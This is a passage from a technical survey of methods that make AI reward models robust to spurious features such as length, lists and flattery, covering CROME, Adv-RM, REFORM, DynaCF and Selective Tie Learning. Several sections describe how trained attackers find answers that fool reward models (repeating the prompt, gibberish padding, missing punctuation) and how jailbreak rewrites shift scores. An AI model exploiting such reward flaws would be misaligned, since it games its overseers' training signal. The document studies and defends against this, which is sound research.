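To make a reward model less fragile, Wu and colleagues trained it to predict quality ratings $s$ and penalised any difference between the score of an answer $y$ and the score of its paraphrase $\tilde y$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2\Big]$$

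Llama 3 70B wrote the paraphrases, and $\alpha$ was 10. This is a direct attempt at counterfactual invariance, at least for the features that a paraphrase changes. Wu and colleagues compared it with ordinary data augmentation, which gives the paraphrase the same rating as the original. Augmentation also penalises disagreement, only much less. Write $r$ and $\tilde r$ for the two scores and $\bar r$ for their average. Then

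$$(r-s)^2 + (\tilde r-s)^2 = 2(\bar r-s)^2 + \tfrac12(r-\tilde r)^2$$

so disagreement has a quarter of the weight of inaccuracy, whereas in the penalised objective it has ten times the weight.

The table shows accuracy on the original pairs and then on the transformed ones.

| RewardBench category | Ordinary training | Paraphrases as extra data | Paraphrase penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 93.0% → 80.8% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
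| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% | 67.5% → 54.6% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 79.8% → 72.6% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 85.2% → 67.0% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The penalty gives the smallest drop in accuracy in every category, but also the lowest accuracy on the original pairs, so the smaller drop is partly due to a lower starting point. On the transformed pairs, it still has the highest accuracy in every category except Safety.

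The penalty carries over surprisingly well to transformations that look nothing like a paraphrase. Oddly, it hardly helped with paraphrases themselves in two categories. On Chat Hard, paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 6.6 points without the penalty and 6.4 with it, and on Reasoning the drop grew from 4.9 to 5.5 points. Perhaps the penalty makes scores less sensitive to wording in general, without teaching the model much about which changes preserve meaning. The resulting reward model was still more useful than the ordinary one. When Wu and colleagues used each model to choose among 64 answers, or to choose answers for further training, an AI judge preferred the results from the penalized model up to 59% of the time.

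### CROME: rewriting one attribute at a time

Srivastava and colleagues' method, CROME, combines rewriting with RRM's unrelated prompts. Its rewrites are meant to change causal attributes and leave everything else unchanged, the reverse of a twin. This can still reduce a reward model's reliance on spurious features, because if two answers differ in accuracy but have the same length, length can't explain why one of them wins. The developer doesn't need to know which features are spurious, but still has to trust a list of causal attributes.

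Srivastava and colleagues use a language model, which they call the oracle, to write that list and do the rewriting. In most of their experiments, the oracle was Gemini 2.0 Flash. One of their examples starts from a chosen and a rejected answer to a user's request for a table with two potential causes of global warming.

1. **List the attributes.** The oracle reads the question and both answers, and names five attributes with weights that add up to 1. Here they were accuracy (0.3), completeness (0.25), clarity (0.2), format (0.15) and conciseness (0.1). For each attribute it also lists five specific things that would raise or lower it.
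2. **Degrade the chosen answer.** The oracle writes five worse versions, each worse on one attribute. In the version with lower accuracy, greenhouse gases warm the planet by making the sky brighter. The original answer wins against each of these.
3. **Upgrade the rejected answer.** The oracle writes five better versions in the same way. The one with higher accuracy explains that the gases trap heat. Each upgraded version wins against the original rejected answer.
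4. **Check the rewrites.** A further prompt asks whether each rewrite changed the intended attribute. Nine of the ten passed in this example. The more concise version of the rejected answer failed.
5. **Add tie-labelled pairs.** Two answers to the same question go under an unrelated prompt and get a tie label. In another example, two answers about the themes of a seventeenth-century comedy appear under a question about serial ports.
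6. **Filter.** A reward model trained on the original data scores every new pair, and only those that miss their target by more than 0.2 stay. A preference pair survives if the model gives the right answer a probability below 80%, and a tie survives if the model gives either answer more than 70%.

Each original pair yields about ten attribute pairs and ten ties, which makes the dataset 21 times its original size before filtering and about 3.5 times after.

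Some of the tie-labelled pairs consist of an answer and its rewrite under an unrelated prompt. They are included because a rewrite often changes more than the intended attribute. For example, a clearer version of an answer may also be longer, so the attribute pair rewards length along with clarity. Neither clarity nor length helps under the unrelated prompt, so the two versions tie.

Format and conciseness are slightly awkward entries on the list of causal attributes, because Srivastava and colleagues give formatting and length as typical spurious features. The list makes sense in this example because the user asked for a table, but it means that the oracle determines what counts as spurious for each prompt.

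### The combined loss

CROME trains on all the pairs at once. Let $\Delta$ be the score gap between the two answers in a pair. The objective is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{\text{original and attribute pairs}} \log\sigma(\Delta) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\text{tie-labelled pairs}} \ell_{\text{tie}}(\Delta)$$

$$\ell_{\text{tie}}(\Delta) = -\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

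The first sum is the usual pairwise preference loss, where $\Delta$ is the winner's score minus the loser's. The tie loss is the same preference loss averaged over both possible winners. Its slope is $\sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac12$, so minimizing it moves $\Delta$ towards zero whichever response scores higher. The tie loss is 0.693 when the scores are equal and 1.127 when they differ by 2. The experiments used $\lambda = 1$.

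The paper by Srivastava and colleagues has a minus sign in front of $\lambda$ in both its June 2025 and ICLR 2026 versions. Since the tie loss is already positive, minimising that expression would push tied answers as far apart as possible. According to the accompanying text, the term should bring $\Delta$ close to zero, so the minus sign is presumably a misprint.

Even with the right sign, the loss leaves a gap. A tie under an unrelated prompt only restricts how the model scores irrelevant answers. Consider a reward model of the form

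$$r(x,y) = g(x,y)\,\big[q(x,y) + b \cdot \text{length}(y)\big]$$

where $q$ is quality, and $g$ is 1 if the answer is relevant to the prompt and 0 if it isn't. Every irrelevant answer scores zero, so this model satisfies all the tie labels whatever the value of $b$. The attribute pairs don't determine $b$ either if the rewrites keep length fixed, because the length terms cancel. That leaves the original preference data, in which longer answers tend to win. Srivastava and colleagues describe the lesson of the tie labels in almost these terms, as rewarding bullet points only when the content is relevant.

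Labeling a short and a long version of the same relevant answer as a tie would close the gap, but this requires having both versions. Even without such a pair, a neural network may learn the simpler rule that length never matters, though experiments are needed to test this.

### CROME's results

Srivastava and colleagues trained on about 60,000 preference pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset and compared CROME with RRM on RewardBench. They tested both Bradley–Terry reward models, which score each answer separately, and pairwise reward models, which take both answers as input and predict which is better.

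| Base model and type | Average, RRM | Average, CROME | Chat Hard, RRM | Chat Hard, CROME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, pairwise | 82.54 | 87.84 | 71.05 | 72.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Bradley–Terry | 83.46 | 85.46 | 69.15 | 65.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, pairwise | 82.04 | 83.15 | 64.80 | 61.73 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Bradley–Terry | 78.20 | 80.81 | 59.65 | 58.66 |
| Gemma 2 2B, pairwise | 66.23 | 70.69 | 43.75 | 50.00 |
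| Gemma 2 2B, Bradley–Terry | 66.95 | 72.45 | 49.34 | 53.62 |

CROME has a higher average than RRM in all six settings. In the first row, the gain comes mostly from Safety (74.70 to 87.14) and Reasoning (87.27 to 94.39). On Chat Hard, CROME does worse in three of the six. It also does worse there when a weaker oracle, Gemma 3 27B, writes the variants (68.75 against 72.04), although its average is still 2.6 points higher.

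The results on other data are also mixed. On held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, the pairwise CROME model is right 74.0% of the time, slightly less than the ordinary reward model (74.6%) and RRM (75.2%). Some loss like this is normal for robust training. On the newer RewardBench 2, CROME scores higher than RRM overall (63.56 against 61.97), and its factuality score is almost ten points higher. But it does worse than the ordinary reward model on mathematics (61.75 against 63.93) and on following precise instructions (31.87 against 33.75).

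The most relevant test for spurious features uses the 1,105 RewardBench pairs in which the correct answer is at least 20 tokens shorter than the wrong one. CROME picks the correct answer 83.1% of the time, RRM 68.6% and the ordinary reward model 65.3%. When the correct answer is at least 100 tokens shorter, CROME's accuracy stays at 83.2% while the other two decline slightly. CROME achieves this without deliberately varying length, though the oracle sometimes lists conciseness as a causal attribute, in which case some training pairs reward brevity directly. Some of the gain may also come from safety questions, where the right answer is often a short refusal and CROME is better anyway.

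Srivastava and colleagues tested whether CROME merely copies the oracle's opinions or benefits from having more data. The oracle, Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged 84.96 when it judged the RewardBench pairs itself, about three points less than the much smaller model trained on its rewrites. It judged without a list of attributes or any special prompt, so it might have done better with more help. Giving RRM 50% more data left its score at 82.55. The researchers estimate that the rewriting costs roughly $120 for 600,000 answers, compared with $300 of computing time to train RRM.

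CROME averaged 72.7% and RRM 64.7% on the CROME paper's own reconstruction of reWordBench, which had not been released. The gap varied widely in a comparison covering 23 transformations. CROME scored about 50 points higher than RRM on each of two jailbreak prompts, which try to get a model to accept harmful requests. It scored 31 points lower than RRM on a transformation that appends the wrong program to the right one and vice versa.

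### What the tie-labelled pairs contribute

Srivastava and colleagues also trained CROME without tie-labelled pairs and with other kinds of tie-labelled pairs. Some paired an answer with its paraphrase. Others paired the chosen answer with a "causally aligned" version of the rejected one, which the oracle rewrote to match the chosen answer's causal attributes while keeping the rejected answer's style. The table shows the difference from RRM in percentage points for the pairwise Gemma 2 9B model.

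| Tie-labelled pairs | RewardBench average | Chat Hard | reWordBench average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +3.5 | −7.0 | +9.2 |
| Unrelated prompt | +5.4 | +0.7 | +8.1 |
| Paraphrase | +3.3 | −7.6 | +9.9 |
| Causally aligned | +3.4 | −5.3 | +12.5 |
| Unrelated prompt and causally aligned | +4.6 | −1.1 | +11.3 |

In Srivastava and colleagues' results, reward models trained with two of the four kinds of tie-labelled pair score slightly worse on RewardBench than those trained with none. The same is true of pairs with unrelated prompts on reWordBench. These results don't support the paper's claim that every kind is better than none.

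The attribute pairs alone account for most of CROME's advantage over RRM, including nearly all of it on Safety and Reasoning. The unrelated prompts add about two points to the RewardBench average, almost entirely by repairing a large drop on Chat Hard, but they don't seem to help at all on reWordBench, the benchmark that measures invariance. The causally aligned pairs, in which two relevant answers share their causal attributes and differ in style, help most on reWordBench and are also the closest to twins. This fits the argument about the training loss, that a tie between irrelevant answers needn't affect how the model scores relevant ones. But this is only one set of experiments, and some of the differences are small.

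### Selecting the best of many answers

Best-of-$N$ selection draws $N$ answers from a language model and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. It is a harder test of the reward model than a fixed benchmark, because a larger $N$ makes it more likely that some answer has a rare feature that the reward model overrates.

In a comparison by Srivastava and colleagues with GPT-4 as the judge, answers selected by CROME beat those selected by RRM 28.0% of the time and lost 14.1% of the time at $N = 4$, with ties in the rest. At $N = 32$, they won 45.5% of the time and lost 22.0%. CROME won about two-thirds of the untied comparisons at both values of $N$. Its lead grew from 14 to 23 points because the two reward models picked different answers more often at $N = 32$.

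On harmful requests from the WildGuardTest test set, the share that got a harmful answer rose with all three reward models as the number of candidate answers increased from $N = 2$ to $N = 32$. It rose from 32.8% to 42.1% with the ordinary reward model, from 32.5% to 41.7% with RRM, and from 32.2% to 39.4% with CROME. The increase was smallest with CROME, while the rate of refusing harmless requests was about the same.

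Srivastava and colleagues also used the reward models for DPO. CROME gave the best length-adjusted win rate, 59.9%, against 56.2% for RRM and 52.4% for the ordinary reward model. Its answers were only 4% shorter than those from the ordinary reward model. ODIN, a reward model that scores length and quality separately, shortened answers by almost half, but the win rate fell to 41.5%. So a reward model can do well on pairs where the shorter answer is right and still train a language model that writes long answers.

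### Augmentation against named biases

A developer who already knows which features are spurious can target them directly in the rewrites. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues did this for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025).

They first measured how much reward models and people disagree about these features. For each feature, a language model rewrote answers to exaggerate it, and three people judged each of 100 resulting pairs. Four reward models disagreed with the majority of the judges in 39.4% of cases on average. The exaggerated features correlated weakly and negatively with people's choices ($-0.12$), but clearly and positively with those of a strong reward model ($+0.36$). The training data partly explain this, since annotators had picked the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two answers used one.

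To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer showed a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original label. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change on RewardBench. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases to overcorrection, since the reward models had not favored lists or flattery more than people did before the correction.

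The design makes overcorrection likely because it adds jargon only to the rejected answer. Each new pair is a reasonable variant, since a worse answer with added jargon is still worse. But in the toy scorer that adds $b$ times a spurious feature to quality, the new pairs have a score gap of $1-b$. Their loss keeps falling as $b$ becomes more negative, which teaches the model to penalize jargon rather than ignore it. A second variant, with jargon added only to the chosen answer, would have a gap of $1+b$. Both the worst-case loss and the average loss over the two variants are lowest at $b=0$.

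*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) focuses on length and varies length and content separately. From 50,000 sampled pairs in which the preferred answer was longer, GPT-4o-mini wrote about 474,000 variants with the same content but a different length, and about 471,000 with different content but about the same length. A separate classifier checked whether the content had stayed the same.

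Kim and colleagues then looked for pairs in which length decides the outcome. Suppose a reward model prefers the long answer A to the short answer B. If it switches to B when A is cut to B's length, that is a flip. They counted a pair as length-biased if more than half of its variants caused a flip, which was true of 47% of the pairs. For these pairs, they added the flipped comparisons to the training data with B as the winner, along with comparisons between an answer and a degraded version of equal length. The label for B comes from the reward model's own ranking at equal length, so nothing outside the model confirms that B is better.

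The main test used Chatbot Arena votes in which people had preferred a much shorter answer. The original reward model, based on the small OpenLLaMA 3B, matched these votes 24.9% of the time, and full retraining raised this to 49.3%. This removes the preference for longer answers, but random guessing would also score 50%. On RewardBench, all the reward models in the study averaged between 48.6% and 50.6%. The retrained model's accuracy on the benchmark's ordinary chat questions fell from 71.8% to 49.1%, so it may have learned to ignore length without learning which other features to use.

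Yet the language model trained with this reward model improved. Its length-adjusted win rate against Llama 2 7B rose from 19.0% to 37.2%, and its answers became 45% shorter. Shorter answers alone can't explain the improvement, because the model trained with ODIN wrote equally short answers and won only 12.2%. The reward model was close to chance on RewardBench, so it probably learned something that RewardBench doesn't measure.

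### Averages instead of maxima

None of these methods takes a maximum over variants. Most of them add up the losses on whatever variants they keep.

Wu and colleagues penalise the difference from a single paraphrase, so they have no list of variants to search. The majority rule of Kim and colleagues counts a pair with one flip in ten variants as unbiased, whereas worst-case training would concentrate on that one variant.

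The filter in RRM and CROME comes closer to worst-case training. In the toy example with one reversed variant in ten, average training gave length a weight of $b = 1.57$. A scorer with that weight gives the better answer a probability of 93% on the nine common variants and 36% on the reversed one. The filter would drop the nine and keep the reversed one. The original pair always stays in the data and balances the reversed variant, so retraining gives $b = 0$, the same as worst-case training.

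This depends on the numbers happening to balance. If two reversed variants had passed the filter, retraining would give $b = -0.48$, a scorer that favors short answers. The common variants would then have the higher loss, but the filter runs only once, with the old model, and has already removed them. Worst-case training would select them at the next step, moving $b$ back towards zero.

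## Choosing the variants on which the reward model fails

RRM and CROME use a reward model's errors only once, to filter existing variants. Several newer methods use these errors to find new training data or to weight examples, which brings them closer to maximizing the loss over variants.

### Searching for answers that fool the model

The most direct approach is to train an attacker. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use reinforcement learning to teach a language model to write answers that a reward model overrates. Their method, Adv-RM, doesn't start from an existing answer, so no original label carries over. It needs another sign that a high score is undeserved, and uses a second reward model for this. Let $r_1$ be the score from the model under attack and $r_2$ the score from the second model, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation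 1. The attacker's reward is

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ r_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $T(x)$ is the average score of ordinary answers to the prompt, $\lambda$ is between 8 and 12, and $C$ is large enough to make the second case always worse than the first. The attacker therefore looks for answers that the first model rates above average and the second rates very low. The rest of the method is simple:

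1. Collect the answers that the attacker writes during its training.
2. Keep an answer if it still beats $T(x)$ and the two models disagree about it far more than usual (by at least 1.96 standard deviations).
3. Pair it with an ordinary answer of above-average score, and label the ordinary answer as the winner.
4. Add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data and train a new reward model from scratch.
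5. Attack the new model. After two rounds, the attacks stopped working.

Nobody checks the labels during this process. Bukharin and colleagues justify them with a simulation that uses a large reward model in place of human judgement. Disagreement between the two smaller models had a correlation of −0.05 with quality on ordinary answers and −0.70 on the attacker's answers. Strong disagreement is thus a reasonable sign of a bad answer, but mild disagreement indicates little about quality.

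Human annotators then compared 50 pairs for each of three leading reward models. The attack succeeded in 100% of cases against a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, 83% against a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model and 79% against a 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, the smaller Nemotron model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the larger one to answers without punctuation. Attacks on one model rarely worked on another, so a fixed list of variants would probably have missed most of these errors.

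The repaired reward models mainly made training more stable. Language models trained with them kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with an ordinary reward model, although in the simulation their best quality was only slightly higher. Reward-model accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. Using many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the attacker's answers are too similar to each other.

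Adv-RM has a blind spot that matters for spurious features. Suppose that both reward models score an answer as its quality $q$ plus $b$ times its length, plus an error $e_1$ or $e_2$ of their own. The attacker's reward is then

$$r_1 - \lambda r_2 = -(\lambda-1)\,(q + b\cdot\text{length}) + e_1 - \lambda e_2$$

With $\lambda = 10$, each extra unit of length lowers the attacker's reward by $9b$, so the attacker avoids this shortcut, which both models share, and finds errors that only one model makes. In the simulation, the two models differed only in the order of their training data, so they should have shared most shortcuts. Bukharin and colleagues nevertheless report little exploitation of length afterwards, so the blind spot may be less serious than the formula suggests. Using a second reward model trained on different data, as they did in the attacks on the three leading models, should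 also reduce it.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, do without a second reward model. Their method, REFORM, relies on language models that already tend to write good or bad answers. To find a good answer that the reward model underrates, they take a language model trained on the preferred answers and let the reward model interfere with its choice of words. At each step they consider the five most likely next tokens and choose

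$$\arg\min_{v\,\in\,\text{top 5}} \Big[\, r(x, y_{<i}, v) - \alpha \log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<i}) \,\Big]$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the answer so far, $\pi$ is the language model's probability for the next token, and $\alpha$ sets how much fluency counts. (The paper has a plus sign before $\alpha$, which would favour unlikely tokens and is presumably a misprint.) To find bad answers that the reward model overrates, they train a language model on the same data with the labels reversed and choose tokens that raise the score.

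The limit of five tokens takes the place of the variant neighbourhood. With ten or more, the search found more overrated bad answers, but they were harder to read. The limit only weakly guarantees that a variant's label is right, since a series of likely words can still add up to a worse answer. The filter doesn't check this either, because it keeps a variant whenever the reward model's ranking of it against the other answer in the original pair contradicts the label. However, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 judged the variants to be, on average, about as harmful or harmless as intended.

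REFORM repairs only the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which are the pairs the model gets most clearly right. Earlier work by Pathmanathan and others had found these pairs to be the most influential. In the toy scorer, which adds $b$ times length to quality, the pairs with the lowest loss are those in which the better answer is also longer, and these pairs push $b$ up. A variant that breaks the link between length and quality in those pairs should therefore be especially useful.

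On Anthropic's Helpful–Harmless data, this enlarged the training set from 42,537 to 46,790 pairs, compared with 340,296 for RRM. The increase is exactly two variants per selected pair, so either every candidate passed the filter or 46,790 is an upper limit.

Pathmanathan and Huang tested the retrained model on answers that Llama 3 70B had padded, misspelled, or altered by repeating or capitalising harmful words. The abstract of the 2026 conference version gives an average improvement in robustness of 35–45%, though the model did slightly worse on capitalisation. On unaltered pairs, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on the Anthropic data and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the PKU BeaverTails data. With 512 test pairs per dataset, these drops could easily be due to chance. The model had to be retrained from scratch. When Pathmanathan and Huang instead fine-tuned the existing reward model on the new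 pairs, its accuracy on BeaverTails dropped to 51.5%, about the same as guessing.

### Less weight or more?

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses a few edited versions of each preferred answer to measure how much the reward model currently depends on style. It makes the edits by fixed rules, such as removing headings and bold type, cutting repeated sentences, or replacing flattery with neutral wording, and doesn't search for versions on which the model fails. The rules shorten an answer only if it is much longer than the rejected one. An edited version must share at least 55% of its tokens with the original (85% for mathematics and 75% for code), and mathematical answers and code must keep all their numbers.

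Let $m$ be the score gap between the preferred and the rejected answer, and $m_k$ the gap after the $k$-th edit. The sensitivity of a pair with $K$ valid edits is

$$s = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K |m - m_k| \;+\; \mu\cdot\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K \mathbb{1}[m_k < 0]$$

The second term is an extra penalty for edits that reverse the ranking. The pair's loss then gets the weight

$$w = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s)$$

If one answer in a pair scores 2 points higher than the other, and still scores 1.8 points higher without its headings, the pair's weight is 0.8. If the lead falls to 1 point, the weight drops to the minimum of 0.1. A pair without valid edits keeps its full weight.

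Worst-case training and DynaCF both reduce training on the original pair when an edited version has a higher loss. DynaCF lowers the original's weight without replacing it, while worst-case training ignores the original and trains on the edited version instead. The two methods can therefore seem opposed, since a large drop in the lead means a high loss on the edited version, which leads worst-case training to train on it more.

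The toy scorer shows what difference this makes, with style in place of length. In most pairs, the preferred answer leads by 1 in both quality and style, so the score gap is $1+b$, and an edit that strips the style leaves a gap of 1. In the rest, a plain answer beats a stylish one that is worse by 1, so the gap is $1-b$. There is no style to strip from these plain winners, so DynaCF leaves their weight at 1. For $b$ between 0 and 0.9, the stylish winners get the weight $1-b$, and training settles where

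$$\frac{(1-p)(1-b)}{1+e^{1+b}} = \frac{p}{1+e^{1-b}}$$

where $p$ is the share of plain winners. (Above 0.9, the minimum weight of 0.1 replaces $1-b$.)

| Share of plain winners | $b$ from ordinary training | $b$ from DynaCF weights | $b$ from worst-case training on the same edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 1% | 3.65 | 1.65 | 0 |

In the first row, DynaCF brings $b$ below 1, so the better answer wins every pair. In the second row, the plain winners still get the lower score. DynaCF can only give more influence to counterexamples already in the data, and if there are none, $b$ keeps rising, but more slowly. Worst-case training does better because the stripped answer has a gap of 1 whatever $b$ is. The stylish winners therefore no longer raise $b$, and even a few plain winners can bring it back to zero.

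This comparison assumes that the edited answer still deserves to win. It should lose if the judge picked the original for its neat formatting although its content was worse, or if the edit removed a useful explanation along with some filler. Worst-case training would still push the reward model to rank the edited answer higher, and so teach it to prefer worse content. DynaCF would give the pair little weight, which loses some information but avoids teaching the model a false preference. The penalty for reversed rankings is useful here, because a reversal means that, by the model's scores, only style favored the answer the judge chose.

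It makes sense to give sensitive examples more weight when someone has checked the variants and the labels are reliable, and less weight when the labels are quick votes or the edits are automatic. DynaCF's choice to give them less weight seems reasonable for most preference data today. The methods could also be combined by using worst-case training on the checked variants and lower weights for the rest.

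Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show what can happen when difficult pairs get too much weight. Their objective is a true min–max, but the adversary reweights existing pairs and creates no variants:

$$\min_r \; \max_{q:\; \frac12\sum_i |q_i - \frac1n| \le \rho} \; \sum_{i=1}^n q_i\, \ell_i(r)$$

In each batch, the adversary moves up to a share $\rho$ of the total weight from the pairs with the lowest loss to the pair with the highest. A small Gemma model averaged 72.3 on RewardBench with ordinary training and 72.9 with $\rho = 0.2$, a difference of about one standard error. The average fell to 61.0 at $\rho = 0.4$ and to 46.4 at $\rho = 1$, where the pair with the highest loss in each batch gets all the weight. Mislabelled pairs could explain the decline, since they tend to have the highest loss. But training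 on one pair per batch is also very noisy, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

In DynaCF's own experiments, accuracy improved for both Qwen3 models, and more for the smaller one. On RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of right and wrong answers, overall accuracy rose from 69.0% to 73.1% for the model with 4 billion parameters and from 72.2% to 74.2% for the one with 8 billion. On the hard pairs, where style favours the wrong answer, it rose from 41.3% to 50.0% and from 49.8% to 54.4%, respectively. The smaller model therefore improved only from below chance to chance on these pairs. On RewardBench, the gains were 2.3 points for the smaller model and 0.6 for the larger.

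Liu and colleagues also varied how often they updated the smaller model's sensitivity scores. Using scores from before training reduced overall accuracy on RM-Bench to 66.4%, below ordinary training. Updating them once after a short warm-up gave 67.7%, and updating them continually gave 73.1%. A model that has just started training hasn't yet learned its shortcuts, so its scores pick out the wrong pairs. This supports the worst-case objective's use of a worst variant that changes as the model learns.

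Another experiment is less encouraging for worst-case training. Adding the preference loss on the edited pairs, while keeping the DynaCF weights, lowered the average over three benchmarks from 74.9 to 74.4, or to 73.8 with a larger coefficient. Some of the edits may have been invalid. But the added loss was an average over all the edits, so the experiment doesn't show what training on the maximum loss would do.

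### Choosing ties under a budget

A developer may be able to use only some of the available tie-labelled pairs, and so must also choose among them. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) starts with a pool of pairs in which both answers are equally good but differ in a known spurious feature. It scores the pool with a model trained on the original preferences, selects $k$ ties, and trains a new model from scratch on the preferences and the selected ties. Most of the models are language models trained with DPO, where an answer's score is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability at the start of training.

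If $m_j$ is the score gap on tie $j$, the slope of the tie loss is proportional to $\tanh(m_j/2)$, so a tie has no effect when the gap is zero, and its pull levels off for large gaps. To see how much this pull reduces reliance on the spurious feature, Moya and colleagues define a quantity $E$, the average square of the part of the score gap that comes from spurious features. For models whose scores are linear in the features, adding tie $j$ with a small weight reduces $E$ in proportion to

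$$A_j = \frac{\beta}{2N}\tanh\!\Big(\frac{m_j}{2}\Big)\,\big\langle \nabla E,\; K^{-1} d_j \big\rangle$$

Here $N$ is the number of ordinary comparisons, and $d_j$ is the difference in spurious features between the two answers. The gradient $\nabla E$ is the direction in which reliance grows fastest, and the matrix $K$ describes how strongly the ordinary comparisons resist a change in the spurious weights. The inner product can be negative, so some ties make the problem worse. For small weights, the effects of the individual ties sum, so the best $k$ ties are those with the largest $A_j$.

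Calculating $A_j$ for a neural network is expensive, and $\nabla E$ is usually unknown. Moya and colleagues therefore also try a much simpler rule, which is to choose the ties with the largest score gap in either direction. If the differences $d_j$ follow a suitable normal distribution, the expected value of $A_j$ for a given gap is proportional to

$$m_j \tanh(m_j/2)$$

By this formula, a tie with a gap of 2 is worth about twelve ties with a gap of 0.5. The tie loss also grows with the size of the gap, so the simple rule selects the ties with the highest loss. Like worst-case training, the rule selects inputs on which the model currently does worst, but it chooses among examples instead of among the variants of each example.

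The main language experiments used a small Llama model, 5,000 training comparisons and a pool of 2,000 ties. One task was to recommend hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better, but seven irrelevant details, such as the building's age and the lobby's size, were usually correlated with the better hotel in training. This correlation was reversed at test time. Accuracy was 30.5% without ties, 74.6% with 500 random ties, 92.1% with the 500 ties that had the largest gaps and 95.3% with all 2,000. In the second task, safe answers usually contained more emojis than unsafe ones during training and fewer at test time. Accuracy was 59.3% with 500 random ties, 68.4% with the 500 with the largest gaps and 75.5% with the whole pool.

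The rule that needs more compute did about as well as the simple one on hotels and worse on emojis, so the simple rule seems the better choice. Accuracy on data like the training set did not fall for hotels, but with the whole pool it fell from 96.1% to 92.6% for emojis, where the shortcut had been very reliable.

As with REFORM, further training a finished model worked less well than training a new one from scratch. When Moya and colleagues continued training the original hotel model with all 2,000 ties, it reached only 80.2% on the reversed test, and its average squared score gap between equally good answers rose from 27.4 to 32.8. The model trained from scratch had an average squared gap of 0.48.

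The experiments use artificial correlations that a simple program can remove, unlike correlations with length. Selecting by the largest score gap could also backfire when ties are less reliable. If two answers labeled as a tie differ in quality, a good model will score them differently, and the rule will pick that pair first.

### The full objective and its cost

Each of these methods implements part of the worst-case objective. Adv-RM and REFORM search for failures, but they do so between training runs and without a causal model to limit what changes. DynaCF tracks the model during training but doesn't train on the variants it finds. Selective Tie Learning trains on the worst ties but chooses them only once.

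Searches of recent preprints in December 2026 found no work that runs the full min–max objective for a language reward model over a neighbourhood defined by an SCM. The closest results are other adversarial games. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), one network turns correct reasoning steps into incorrect ones, and a reward model that judges individual steps learns to detect the errors. This is nearly a complete min–max game, but the attacker changes correctness, a causal attribute, so the training makes the reward model more sensitive to errors rather than teaching it to ignore style. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes APO, in which a reward model and a language model take turns adapting to each other. The adversary is the language model being trained, so the answers are realistic, but nothing keeps their causal attributes fixed.

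Adversarial training can still be useful without a causal model. In experiments from *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), language models trained with adversarially trained reward models stayed closer to their starting point, and an AI judge preferred their answers.

| Method | When the model's errors affect the data | Main extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | Between two rounds of training | Training two attackers and two more reward models |
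| REFORM | Once, after a first training run | Guided writing for 5% of pairs, then retraining |
| DynaCF | Throughout training, after a warm-up | Scoring up to four edits per pair (six for code) |
| Selective Tie Learning | Once, after a first training run | Scoring the pool, then retraining |
| Worst-case training on listed variants | At every step | Writing the variants and scoring all of them at every step |

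Adv-RM requires the most compute. Training an ordinary reward model with 8 billion parameters took 32 GPU-hours, while each attacker took 192. Including the final language model, the total was 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. The extra compute may be worthwhile if many later training runs will use the reward model. REFORM avoids training an attacker, but its guided writing is slow because a 200-token answer requires about 1,000 evaluations of the reward model.

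Liu and colleagues report that DynaCF takes 1.12 to 1.13 times as much compute as ordinary training. They base this on the number of operations the hardware performs per hour, which doesn't measure how many operations DynaCF adds. A rough count of those operations puts the upper limit at about 1.7 times. If a forward pass takes one unit of work and a backward pass (the computation of the gradient) takes two, an ordinary pair takes six units, two for the forward passes and four for the backward passes. Scoring four edited answers adds four more. Many pairs have fewer valid edits, and the edited answers are often shorter, so the real figure should be lower.

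Selecting ties saves less compute than the results suggest. By the same count, training on a tie with DPO takes eight units, including two for the reference model, and scoring one takes four. Training on the whole pool of 2,000 takes 16,000 units, while scoring the pool and training on 500 takes 12,000, not counting the training of the first model, which does the scoring. The saving would matter much more if people had to check every tie used for training by hand.

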